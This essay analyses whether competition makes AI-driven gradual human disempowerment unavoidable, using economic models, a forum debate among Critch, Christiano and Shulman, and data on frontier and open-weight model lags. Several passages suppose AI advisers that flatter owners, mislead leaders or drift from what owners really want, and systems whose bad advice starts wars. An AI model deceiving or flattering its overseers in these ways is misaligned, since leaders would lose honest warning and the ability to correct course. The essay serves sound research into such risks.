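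In gradual failure, it matters a great deal how long an actor can hold out against competition. If a country can hold out for thirty years and the handover to AI takes ten, the long-run argument does not rule out that country's restraint. To be effective, though, the restraint would still have to affect what others did during those ten years.

*Anarchy as Architect*, an article by Morgan MacInnes and others in International Studies Quarterly (2024), is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal structure of states. Applied to AI, the worry is that competition could push a government to change how it makes decisions as well as which weapons it buys. If states that delegated more to AI became stronger, a state that valued human officials would have to copy them or accept a weaker position.

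There is historical evidence that competition speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two centuries of data and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. It proposes that this happens because governments fear attack or coercion by others, and their policies to promote technology do track concerns about rising competition. This supports the claim that competition gives states an incentive to adopt new technologies, but it does not show whether one state's refusal would have changed anything.

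Dasdan's *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which treats AI development as a severe coordination failure, offers the war between Russia and Ukraine as a more recent test. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But armies at war have an especially strong reason to match each other, so the example is probably a poor guide to how states behave in peacetime.

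*War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that competition affects states differently depending on the density of the state system. In low-density systems, competition creates larger but more decentralised empires, while in high-density systems it creates larger and more centralised states, provided that independence is valuable. Competition speeds up centralisation only where rulers already have reasons to prefer direct rule. The paper also argues that leaders try to maximise their resources whether or not they face outside competition, so a truce between states would not remove every reason to centralise.

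### The AI Layoff Trap

The arguments so far are verbal, so it is hard to see how much each depends on its assumptions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related problem mathematically. Workers are also customers, so when firms replace them with AI, they reduce the spending that all firms depend on. The model explains why firms would replace workers even if they foresaw this effect.

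Several identical firms sell in the same market, and each chooses what share of its jobs to give to AI. The paper illustrates the model with a few ratios, which are not estimates of any real industry. If a worker costs 100, those ratios give the following numbers:

- AI does the same job for 30, so replacing a worker saves 70.
- Some jobs are harder to hand over than others. Firms start with the easiest, and the cost of integrating AI rises from 0 for the first job to 100 for the last.
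- Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each replaced job therefore destroys 70 in income and 35 in sales.

The change in a firm's profit per job, compared with a world in which nobody automates, is

*sα* − *ℓA* − ½*kα*²

Here *α* is the share of its own jobs that the firm automates, and *A* is the average share across all firms. The saving per job, *s*, is 70; the lost sales per job, *ℓ*, are 35; and *k*, which sets the integration cost, is 100.

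Each firm keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs, but its lost sales depend on how much all firms automate on average, because they charge the same price and share the market equally. With ten firms, each bears only 3.5 of the 35 in sales that it destroys by replacing a worker, and its rivals bear the other 31.5. So the firm keeps automating until the next job costs 66.5 to integrate (70 − 3.5), which happens when AI does 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35%.

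As a result, each firm earns only about 1.2 more per job at 66.5% than if nobody had automated, whereas at 35% each would earn 6.1 more. Workers lose as well, since their average income per original job falls to about 53 instead of 76.

More competition makes this worse:

| Number of firms | Lost sales a firm bears per replaced job | Share of jobs automated | Profit gain per job |
|---|---|---|---|
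| 1 | 35 | 35% | 6.1 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 52.5% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 7 | 63% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 66.5% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 69.7% | 0.1 |

A monopolist stops at 35% automation because it has no rivals to bear the loss. As the number of firms grows without limit, automation approaches 70%, twice the level that would be best for the firms as a group, and the extra profit falls to zero.

A firm that predicts a slump perfectly will make the same decision as one that has never thought about it, because its best choice is 66.5% whatever the others do. Rivals' layoffs reduce its sales, but they do not change what it gains or loses by replacing one more of its own workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress that this differs from a problem of shared expectations, in which firms would only have to agree on the better outcome.

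In one extension of the model, better AI makes the problem worse. If AI also produces more per job than a person does, a firm that automates more than its rivals takes some of their sales. When all the firms try to do this, their gains cancel out, but automation rises further above the best level. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but they remove the problem only if they fall to the cost of AI.

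### Holding back alone in the model

If one of the ten firms stops at 35% anyway, it loses about 5 per job compared with following the others. Its nine rivals gain about 10 between them, because the firm's workers keep their wages and spend some of the money. The rivals do not automate more in response, since 66.5% is still their best choice.

A restrained firm improves the outcome at its own expense, like the lone firm in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. The basic model supports the part of the argument about incentives, but in it rivals do not replace restrained firms. The extension in which AI raises output includes some replacement, because a restrained firm loses sales to its rivals. But all the firms are identical, so the model does not show whether a firm with principles would survive among firms without them.

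A little restraint also costs a firm much less than a lot of restraint. A firm that stopped automating at 60% instead of 66.5% would lose only 0.2 per job, and its rivals would gain about 2 between them. The firm's loss is small because automating the last jobs saves barely more than it costs.

Pacts work in a similar way. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% of their jobs. Each would gain about 1 per job compared with no pact, while each firm outside the pact would gain about 2.5 without giving up anything. Only a pact of all ten would lower automation to 35%, and any member could then gain about 5 by secretly returning to 66.5%.

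Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give three more reasons why such a pact would not form. The damage is spread over so many firms that no pair of them has much reason to negotiate. Rivals cannot observe how much a firm has automated. Automation is also expensive to reverse, so the threat of later retaliation may not deter cheating. Unlike the temptation to cheat, these are assumptions that could be false in a particular industry. For example, they suggest that a tax authority could measure automation approximately, using mandatory reports, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. If it can, a pact might also be enforceable if its auditor had the same powers.

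### Which policies change the incentive

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge a policy by whether it changes a firm's incentive to replace the next worker. The table applies their formulas to the ten-firm example.

| Policy | Effect on automation |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income paid from general revenue | Stays at 66.5% |
| Tax on profits | Stays at 66.5% |
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 65% | Rises to about 68%, but the best level for the firms rises to 52.5% |
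| Giving workers all the profits | Falls to about 64% |
| Pact among five firms | Falls to 52.5% in those five and stays at 66.5% in the rest |
| Tax of 31.5 on each automated job | Falls to 35% |

A basic income raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm replaces the next worker, so it cannot affect that decision. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the 31.5 in lost sales that would otherwise fall on its rivals.

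Firms might still oppose the tax. At 35% automation, each would pay about 11 per job and end up worse off than with no tax. If the government returned the revenue to firms in equal payments, regardless of how much each had automated, each would earn the full 6.1, but the laid-off workers would get none of the revenue.

This ranking depends on conditions stated in the paper, including many firms, incomplete recovery of lost wages, and automation that rivals cannot observe or write into contracts. It leaves out administrative costs and politics. The tax also weakens any claim that no single actor has an effective choice, since one government in a closed economy could impose it and correct the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a country acting alone could drive automation abroad, and suggest international coordination or border charges, as in carbon policy. In an open economy,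 then, governments face the same difficulty in acting alone that firms do.

The ranking also changes if AI becomes very cheap and easy to install. Once the saving is large enough, replacing everyone maximises the firms' joint profit, so there is nothing for the automation tax to correct. The lost wages still do not return to households, and the paper then favours a basic income funded by a tax on profits. A pact among profit-seeking firms would not restrain automation at that point, because even acting together they would want full automation.

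### Lost demand is not lost control

The harm in *The AI Layoff Trap* is lost demand. No AI system in the paper escapes oversight, and the worst outcome is an economy with fewer jobs and lower profits. Even this harm is uncertain. Owners save more of their income than workers do, but in a frictionless economy interest rates would fall until other people borrowed and spent the extra savings, so spending would move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection but argue that it fails when interest rates are already near zero or laid-off workers cannot borrow. Their model has no interest rate, so it cannot settle whether the objection holds. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be easy to detect. US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI in about 55,000 of them.

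The reasoning about shared harm also applies to loss of control. If each firm keeps the whole benefit of giving decisions to AI but bears only a small part of the danger, it will delegate more than is good for the group, even if it fully understands the danger. Each firm's share of the danger shrinks further as more firms join. The argument applies best to a small company in a crowded market, which bears almost none of the harm it causes and whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

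Some of the model's reassuring features do not carry over to loss of human control. A monopolist has a selfish reason to limit lost sales because it bears them itself, whereas the harm from losing control would fall on everyone, including people who own no shares. Suppose the owners of each of ten firms bear a hundredth of that harm. A firm acting alone would then count only a hundredth of the harm when deciding what to delegate, and a pact of all ten would count only a tenth. Firms would also notice falling sales in their accounts, while a gradual loss of control might be profitable until it was too late to reverse.

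In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic about individual action. Each layoff in the model reduces demand by the same amount, so no single firm can tip the outcome. But if human control is lost at a threshold, one firm or state might tip it, and a rule derived from harm that adds up steadily would not apply to that actor.

### Whether racing is always the better choice

The claim about incentives is strongest if racing is a dominant choice, one that leaves an actor better off whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive dominance from their assumptions about the market but do not measure whether those assumptions hold. Dasdan relies on dominance in a much wider range of cases and gives less support for it.

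Dasdan's formal model is about working hours. When workers become more productive, a firm can shorten their hours and produce the same amount, or keep the hours and produce more. Producing more wins market share but costs more in wages than shortening hours would. His proof that firms will produce more assumes that the gain from market share exceeds the extra labour cost.

The assumption can fail in his own formulas. Suppose ten equal firms share a fixed 1,000 in revenue and productivity rises by 25%. Compared with shortening its hours, a firm that expands gains about 22 in revenue if the others shorten theirs and about 18 if they expand too. If its original payroll was 60, keeping the longer hours costs an extra 12 in wages, so expanding is dominant. If its payroll was 95, the extra cost is 19, so the firm would expand if the others shortened their hours but not if they all expanded, and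 neither choice is dominant.

Dasdan defends the assumption with historical evidence that firms usually did expand. But those firms' rivals were expanding too, and dominance requires that a firm would still expand if all its rivals held back. Firms in an assurance game would also race if none of them trusted the others. We therefore cannot infer from the record of a race which game the firms were in, and the two games need different remedies.

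For AI, Dasdan argues in words rather than with a payoff model. He says that if competitors hold back, an actor gains a decisive lead by accelerating, and if they accelerate, it must do the same to avoid elimination. But he also argues that the expected value of winning is negative, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system. In that case, an actor whose rivals have all stopped might prefer to stop too, and racing would not be dominant. Dasdan could reply that an actor racing alone might have time to be careful, but then dominance depends on how dangerous the technology is without a close race, which he does not estimate. He admits that actors may discount the catastrophic risks or believe they can control them, in which case they would act on those beliefs rather than on the true payoffs.

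Dasdan also scores the difficulty of coordination on a "Tragedy Index", which gives AI governance 3,981 and climate change and nuclear rivalry 1,000 each. Each score is the geometric mean of five ratings that he assigned himself, on a scale where each step multiplies a rating by ten. A net difference of three steps accounts for the whole gap between AI and nuclear rivalry. He describes the gap as orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about four. The index reflects his own judgement that AI is harder to govern, so it is not independent evidence for that judgement.

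His European evidence has a similar weakness. Germans work around 1,350 hours a year and Americans around 1,800, which seems to show that a country can hold back and survive. Dasdan treats this as confirmation of his theory because the restraint is partial, costly and eroding. He says that coordination without any easing of the underlying conditions would refute the theory. But he judges those conditions himself, so he could make almost any partial success fit.

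### How much variation the process could survive

A process that withstands small disturbances may still fail under large ones. Critch's walkers would still reach the restaurant if one of them dropped out, but probably not if the restaurant had closed.

Critch varies which jobs firms automate first and whether banks automate or become irrelevant. These changes are small because competition is equally strong in every version. In one version, governments try to regulate, but other countries undercut their rules. He does not write a version in which the largest economies adopt the same rules early, or one in which automation brings only a slight advantage. Paul Christiano thinks the penalty for holding back could be small.

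The same author also chose the changes and the endings in all three versions, so they illustrate what a robust process would look like but cannot establish that this one is robust. Critch suggests, perhaps correctly, that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them fairly realistic, but a story that is easy to imagine can still be unlikely.

A mathematical model is a better test because anyone can change the numbers and see when the result stops holding. Suppose that AI in the layoff model costs 90 instead of 30 and takes no effort to install. Replacing a worker now saves only 10 and still destroys 35 in sales. With ten firms, each bears only 3.5 of that loss, less than the 10 it saves, so all of them automate completely. Each ends up 25 per job worse off than if none had automated, but a firm that refused alone would be 31.5 per job worse off.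 This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is the same whichever firms are involved, as Critch would predict.

The same is true with four firms, each of which bears 8.75 of the loss. With three, each bears about 11.7, more than it saves, and nobody automates. If two of the four firms merged, the new company would bear 17.5 of the loss and keep its workers, but the other two would still automate completely. If those two merged as well, nobody would automate. The outcome depends heavily on how the firms divide the market, but swapping one firm for another of the same size would change nothing.

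Critch himself cites policy research which found that competition has sometimes produced races to the top or to the middle, and that its effects probably differ by industry. Whether AI resembles the industries where standards fell depends on the size of the penalty, the number of serious rivals, and how completely they would replace one that stopped. None of his three versions changes any of these factors.

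## The case that a few powerful actors could have stopped it

After Critch posted the production web on an online forum, two commenters questioned assumptions that all three of his versions share. Paul Christiano thought a company or country could keep serving human values while staying almost as competitive. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, thought a handful of governments were strong enough to halt the process once they saw where it led. Both also doubted that competition alone could ruin everyone, because they thought the AI systems would first have to fail their owners.

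### What governments could force

Shulman starts by pointing out how concentrated power is. He put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion, which gives the two blocs about 42% of the total. He seems to have mixed two measures, since his figure for China uses market exchange rates and his world figure adjusts for local prices. At market exchange rates, the world economy was then about $85 trillion, so the blocs' share was nearly two thirds. He added that AI and computing were even more concentrated.

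Powerful governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than their own extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Inside a country, a board may feel it must automate or go under, but the state can stop both the company and its competitors from automating. Between countries, Shulman thinks the governments that matter are few enough to bargain, and that they could give up a lot for safety and still be ahead of everyone smaller. He expects them to be about as motivated to prevent an AI catastrophe as to avoid nuclear war, and much more motivated than they are to cut carbon emissions, because the leaders themselves would die.

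The major powers would also know what was coming. If AI systems serve their owners well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, each government's own AI will warn it about the dangers of conflict and of letting some country become a haven for unregulated AI. In Critch's version 1c, strict countries lose business to lax ones. Shulman's answer is that the major powers would make the lax countries comply.

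The number of actors matters even without a bargain. Suppose an unrestrained race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, to which all actors contribute equally. Each values avoiding the catastrophe at 100 and racing at 5. With 100 actors, one that stopped would cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so it would gain 0.2 and give up 5. With two actors, one that stopped would cut the risk by 10 points and gain 10, so both would stop without any agreement. But a government that feared domination by its rival might value staying in the race at 30, and then even two governments would carry on unless they could make a deal. The example assumes that nobody replaces an actor that stops.

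Shulman allows two exceptions. AI might let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers can block them. The United States and China might also wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with good advice, though he thinks they probably wouldn't. His argument is about a small group, and he does not say one government would be enough.

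### Whether the AI systems must first fail their owners

Christiano asked why the companies in the production web would end up maximising production if their AI systems served their shareholders. A company with well-aligned AI would stay competitive because it would automate just as fully, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, but the proceeds would go to its owners. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for people as other systems work to secure electricity. An AI chief executive that saw disaster approaching could also simply tell the board.

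Critch replied that by then the boards have given up such conversations. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the members' wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody manages to arrange it, partly because of antitrust law. Critch counts this AI as highly aligned because it does what it was told. He treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that small shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

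Christiano would not call such a system aligned. To him, a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. The dispute is partly about a word, but another commenter pointed out that it also involves a factual question about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can check an AI chief executive in a couple of days and companies still skip the check, the harm comes from competition. If a proper check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the technical problem is still unsolved, and Christiano is right about where to work.

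Serving a company is also different from serving the people who own it. A third commenter pointed out that an investor can own shares in a company that poisons the place where she lives, or in two companies, one of which profits by destroying the other. Some of her shares may rise even though she is worse off overall. An AI that pursued the share price would make such conflicts worse without disobeying anyone. Governments already restrain companies in these cases, which brings the argument back to Shulman.

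### What it costs to keep some resources for people

Critch feared that actors that seek only more resources would outcompete those that also spend some on human purposes. Christiano replied that if the average actor reinvests 99% of its income and he reinvests only 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

The loss is smaller than that. If growth is proportional to saving, the 95% saver grows about 4% more slowly than the average, since 95/99 is about 0.96. An actor that grows more slowly by a fraction *d* keeps *G*^(−*d*) of its original share once the economy has grown by a factor of *G*. With Christiano's numbers, the saver keeps about 69% of its share. To lose half, it would have to grow about 7.5% more slowly. Christiano's error therefore makes his own argument look weaker, but the result is very sensitive to the difference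 in growth rates.

| How much more slowly the actor grows | Share kept after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth | After 1,000,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (Christiano's example) | 83% | 69% | 57% |
| 10% | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

A small slowdown is enough to move a country down the table. Suppose the rivals' economies double every ten months, and human review of important decisions stretches one country's doubling time to a year. That country grows 17% more slowly. When its rivals have grown 10,000-fold, after about eleven years, it has 22% of its original share.

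Christiano says that pure accumulators win "very, very slowly", and at present growth rates he is plainly right. An economy growing at 3% a year would take more than 300 years to grow 10,000-fold. If AI made it double every year, the same growth would take just over 13 years.

The shares also don't show how rich everyone becomes. A country that grew at half its rivals' rate would still be 100 times richer than when it started. It could feed its people and run its courts many times over, but with 1% of its former share it could hardly defend itself against a hostile neighbour. Christiano also thinks such competition would do harm mainly through war or insecure property rights, so people should be discussing treaties that might prevent it. He adds that taxes already move much more from high savers to low savers than his example involves. Low-tax countries might gain from this, but again slowly.

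He cited Shulman's argument about settling space to support the claim that the disadvantage stays small in the very long run. A civilisation that cares about happiness can expand about as fast as one that cares only about expanding, because the extra instructions would add almost nothing to the weight of its probes. It can then pursue happiness once there is nowhere left to settle. The economist Robin Hanson accepted this but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

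The same condition applies to companies and states. Christiano's 95% saver delegates everything to AI, competes as hard as anyone and keeps a slice of the proceeds, which is possible only if the AI hands them over. In his 2021 story, alignment has failed and the only restraint left is to shut the systems down, which he says would make a country militarily irrelevant. These claims are consistent, because actors whose AI serves them can keep human values without losing much ground to competitors, but trying to keep them without such AI may be ruinous. Neither side offered evidence of what firms and countries have actually lost by adopting AI more slowly.

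### A drift too small to call a meeting about

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He answered Shulman with a story about two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture comes to prefer efficient business practices to those values. The shift is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to regulate it together. The subculture makes A more productive, perhaps through fully automated companies, until A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power to suppress the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow. The AI systems faithfully serve the members of both subcultures, but those members have stopped caring whether humanity survives.

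Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of such a race to the bottom ending in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a single AI power taking over the world. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pushing to regulate the industry.

Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence. Critch thought the easiest way for them to do that would often be to invest in the subculture's companies or copy them, which would spread its practices further. He also drew on a suggestion from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values may coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. If so, the parts of each society that care only about production might cooperate across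 borders better than the societies themselves do.

Christiano tested this with the example of American and Chinese widget makers. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate the generosity that Critch's argument requires. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is an ordinary bargain, which the two societies could also make. The exchange ended there, and Christiano seems to have the stronger argument.

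The subculture also needs an advantage large enough to add up over time but small enough to ignore. If B grows 10% more slowly than the rest of the economy, its share halves after the economy doubles ten times. If it grows 4% more slowly, this takes about 25 doublings. Even if output doubled every year, leaders with good forecasts would have years to notice either trend. It is less clear whether they would treat it as an emergency, since each year would look much like the last.

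### Who might be pivotal today

Five years later, Shulman's handful can be named. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capability index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February. All three companies are American. If one of them stopped, its customers could switch within days to another model of about the same quality, so none of the three can decide alone whether such systems are available.

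If all three stopped improving their models, the next in line would be developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten highest-scoring models on a different index at the start of September. The top four were closed, the next four were open, and the best open model trailed the leader by three points. How much time this represents depends on the test:

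- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap in its scores is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.
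- *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

The private tests are probably the better guide, since a developer can tune a model to questions it has seen. Even so, if the leading companies all stopped advancing, others would reach the frontier in less than a year, assuming they kept up their pace without better closed models to learn from. Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about eleven months.

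The American and Chinese governments are in a much stronger position. Washington has legal authority over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and Beijing has it over the makers of Kimi and GLM. Acting together, they could stop nearly every developer near the frontier. If Washington acted alone, Chinese developers could within months reach the level where the American ones had stopped, and then go past it. Washington could therefore change the outcome on its own only if it could also slow China down.

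It might do that through the supply of chips, where there are even fewer companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China by refusing to license their export. If ASML or TSMC stopped work, no rival could take over for years, so both are far harder to replace than any AI developer.

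But a chip supplier can only slow the growth of computing power, since the chips it has already sold keep running. A bank or ministry could go on handing decisions to the AI systems it already had, and in a gradual failure story that may be enough to cause the failure. A supplier is also constrained by its government and its shareholders, who could replace managers that shut down a very profitable business for the good of humanity. Chip suppliers might be more useful in helping governments verify an agreement than in acting alone.

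Open-weight models also limit how long governments have to act. Governments can forbid new releases, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. If the leading companies develop models that are dangerously good at cyberattacks, the great powers may have about half a year before that ability is free to download. Shulman's exception for small actors who catch up before the great powers can block them depends on this delay. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

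### Whether leaders would listen to honest advisers

Shulman's argument came up again after Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from August 2025, asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They would have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants telling them what was about to happen. The critic finds it hard to see what would stop Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the laboratories from coordinating, since there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate the companies. At worst, the critic argues, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then take back whatever the delegates had won.

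The critic does expect most people to lose power, because they will no longer earn wages and states will no longer need their work. But the critic guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses control is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. If that's right, a few actors could have chosen otherwise at every stage, and the problem for everyone else would be that those few had little reason to.

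Jan Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serve it more than they control it. Centuries ago, British monarchs had a real say in taxes and could spend the money. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he can no longer do either. AI systems in government might likewise serve the institution, with officials approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens would fight that change.

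Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. The history fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one, but it still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a person can keep a title long after losing the power. The critic asked why officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and nobody in the thread gave a good answer.

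A simpler doubt is whether good advice changes much. One person replied by asking why political leaders today so regularly appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Kulveit said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan can influence Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. The critic partly conceded the point, saying that advisers would probably get through to leaders about a danger of death but might fail to warn them about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

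A commenter on Critch's post raised a similar problem. He imagined leaders who hand military decisions to AI systems that excel at most things but are bad at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats, sincerely but wrongly advise that this is safe, and start a war that nobody can stop in time. Shulman thought systems that powerful should be able to forecast such a risk. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the systems because they had been right about so much else.

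The critic also tried to make the best case against the critique. In this version, hundreds of people across about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries would have to agree. They don't expect to die, so the danger feels remote. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling systems that say awkward things about AI, until even the owners no longer have an honest one. The blocs can't trust each other's AI either. One country's AI would have to inspect the other's training data and code, but the second country would fear that the inspector was passing secrets home, so each AI would need to be verified before it could verify the other.

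The critic found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, mainly because companies need accurate AI for their own work and could keep truthful models for internal use. That seems fair for the companies, but it is less reassuring about the blocs, where the obstacle is distrust and better advice might only confirm it.

### Whether aligned AI would leave its owners racing

All these disputes depend on whether the danger ends when each AI system does what its owner wants. Shulman thinks reasonably good alignment in this sense would remove most of the risk. Rohin Shah, summarising the exchange for a newsletter, said that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it isn't very plausible if people fix either one. Critch agreed, but he wanted more researchers to work on coordination.

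Others think the race would continue even if AI systems were aligned. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human control as the default outcome even when AI obeys its users and developers, because people will voluntarily give it more and more power. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, took the same position in an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* takes a middle position. After a long discussion with commenters, its author concluded that humanity could probably survive several superintelligent systems as long as only a few governments controlled them.

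Alignment would give an owner honest forecasts and return the proceeds of automation to the owner, who could then keep some for human purposes with little sacrifice. It would not change what owners want from one another. Honest forecasts would not help the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which automate too much even when they foresee the slump. Such forecasts would help a government that could tax or restrain all those firms, or two governments that each preferred to stop if the other did.

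Within one country, Shulman's argument is strong. Between Washington and Beijing, its strength depends on what each thinks it would gain by winning. In a reply to the 2025 critique, another *Gradual Disempowerment* author describes leaders who see the choice clearly and still take a bad deal, in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years and the AI can do as it pleases after that. If enough leaders take such deals, the rest have to compete with them in the meantime. The same author adds that even willing partners have no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating.

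This author's main worry was that aligned AI might exist and still lose in the market. If a system that reliably serves its owner is noticeably slower or weaker than one that doesn't, competition will push owners towards the unreliable one, even though they know how to build aligned AI. The figures for savings apply here too. If an aligned system slowed growth by 4%, its owner would lose less than a third of its share over a 10,000-fold expansion, which a superpower could bear, especially if its main rival made the same choice. If it slowed growth by 50%, the owner would lose 99% of its share, which no government acting alone is likely to accept.

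Governments would have much the same power to intervene whether or not alignment succeeds, but they would not get the same warning if it fails. The AI advisers that Shulman's argument relies on may mislead leaders or tell them only what they like to hear. Leaders would then have to recognise the danger from accidents, their own experts or the public, and agree to act while the AI systems were still telling them that all was well.

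## The case that restraint is available and the race is partly a matter of belief

Carl Shulman thought that a few governments could stop a race once they saw where it led. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop, asked whether it made sense for them to race at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complained that people who feared AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down, often because they assumed that somebody less careful would carry on. She replied that if winning may destroy the winner, having rivals is not automatically a reason to hurry.

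### When a race is worth running

Grace begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Each can spend 1 on weapons, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. She then adds a chance that building weapons destroys everything for both players, and this chance is the same whether one builds or both do.

The table shows one player's payoffs. If neither builds, both get 0. The last two rows change Grace's numbers so that a catastrophe is twenty times as bad as defeat.

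| Chance of catastrophe if anyone builds | Loss in a catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | −2 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | 10 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Build if the rival is more than 20% likely to |
| 80% | 10 | −7 | −9 | −10 | Build if the rival is more than 87.5% likely to |
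| 100% | 10 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |
| 10% | 200 | −12 | −21 | −29 | Build if the rival is more than 60% likely to |
| 10% if one builds, 15% if both do | 200 | −12 | −31 | −29 | Never build |

With Grace's numbers, a player should always build if the danger is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those levels, it should do whatever its rival does, which makes the race an assurance game.

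Grace made up the numbers to show the pattern, and taken literally they do not support her conclusion. She reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, and at that level a player in her game should build. But in her numbers, extinction is no worse than defeat. If it is twenty times worse, a player facing a 10% risk does best to hold back when its rival also holds back.

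Making the catastrophe worse has no such effect once the rival is certain to build. The player then runs the same 10% risk whatever it does, so it decides only whether to spend 1 to escape a 90% chance of defeat. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) derives a similar result for a race already under way in which coming second is worth almost nothing. The shared danger appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the decision. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions under which players deploy a system at an expected loss.

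This cancellation happens only if the second builder adds no danger of its own. In the last row of the table, the second builder raises the risk from 10% to 15%, and a player facing a determined rival loses 29 by holding back and 31 by building. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) shows how much this condition matters. His players decide whether to let an AI system design its own improved successor, which then does the same, and each player gains 1 from starting such a project.

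- If one project does 0.75 of expected damage to each player and a second project doubles it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If one project does 1.5 of damage and a second doubles it, neither player should start, whatever the other does.
- If one project does 1.5 of damage and a second adds nothing, each player should start if it thinks the other is more than a third likely to.

Conitzer thinks the risks from different laboratories probably add up only partly. Two laboratories using similar methods might both be safe or both be disastrous, so the second would add little danger. But if the second also makes the first spend less time on safety, it could add a great deal.

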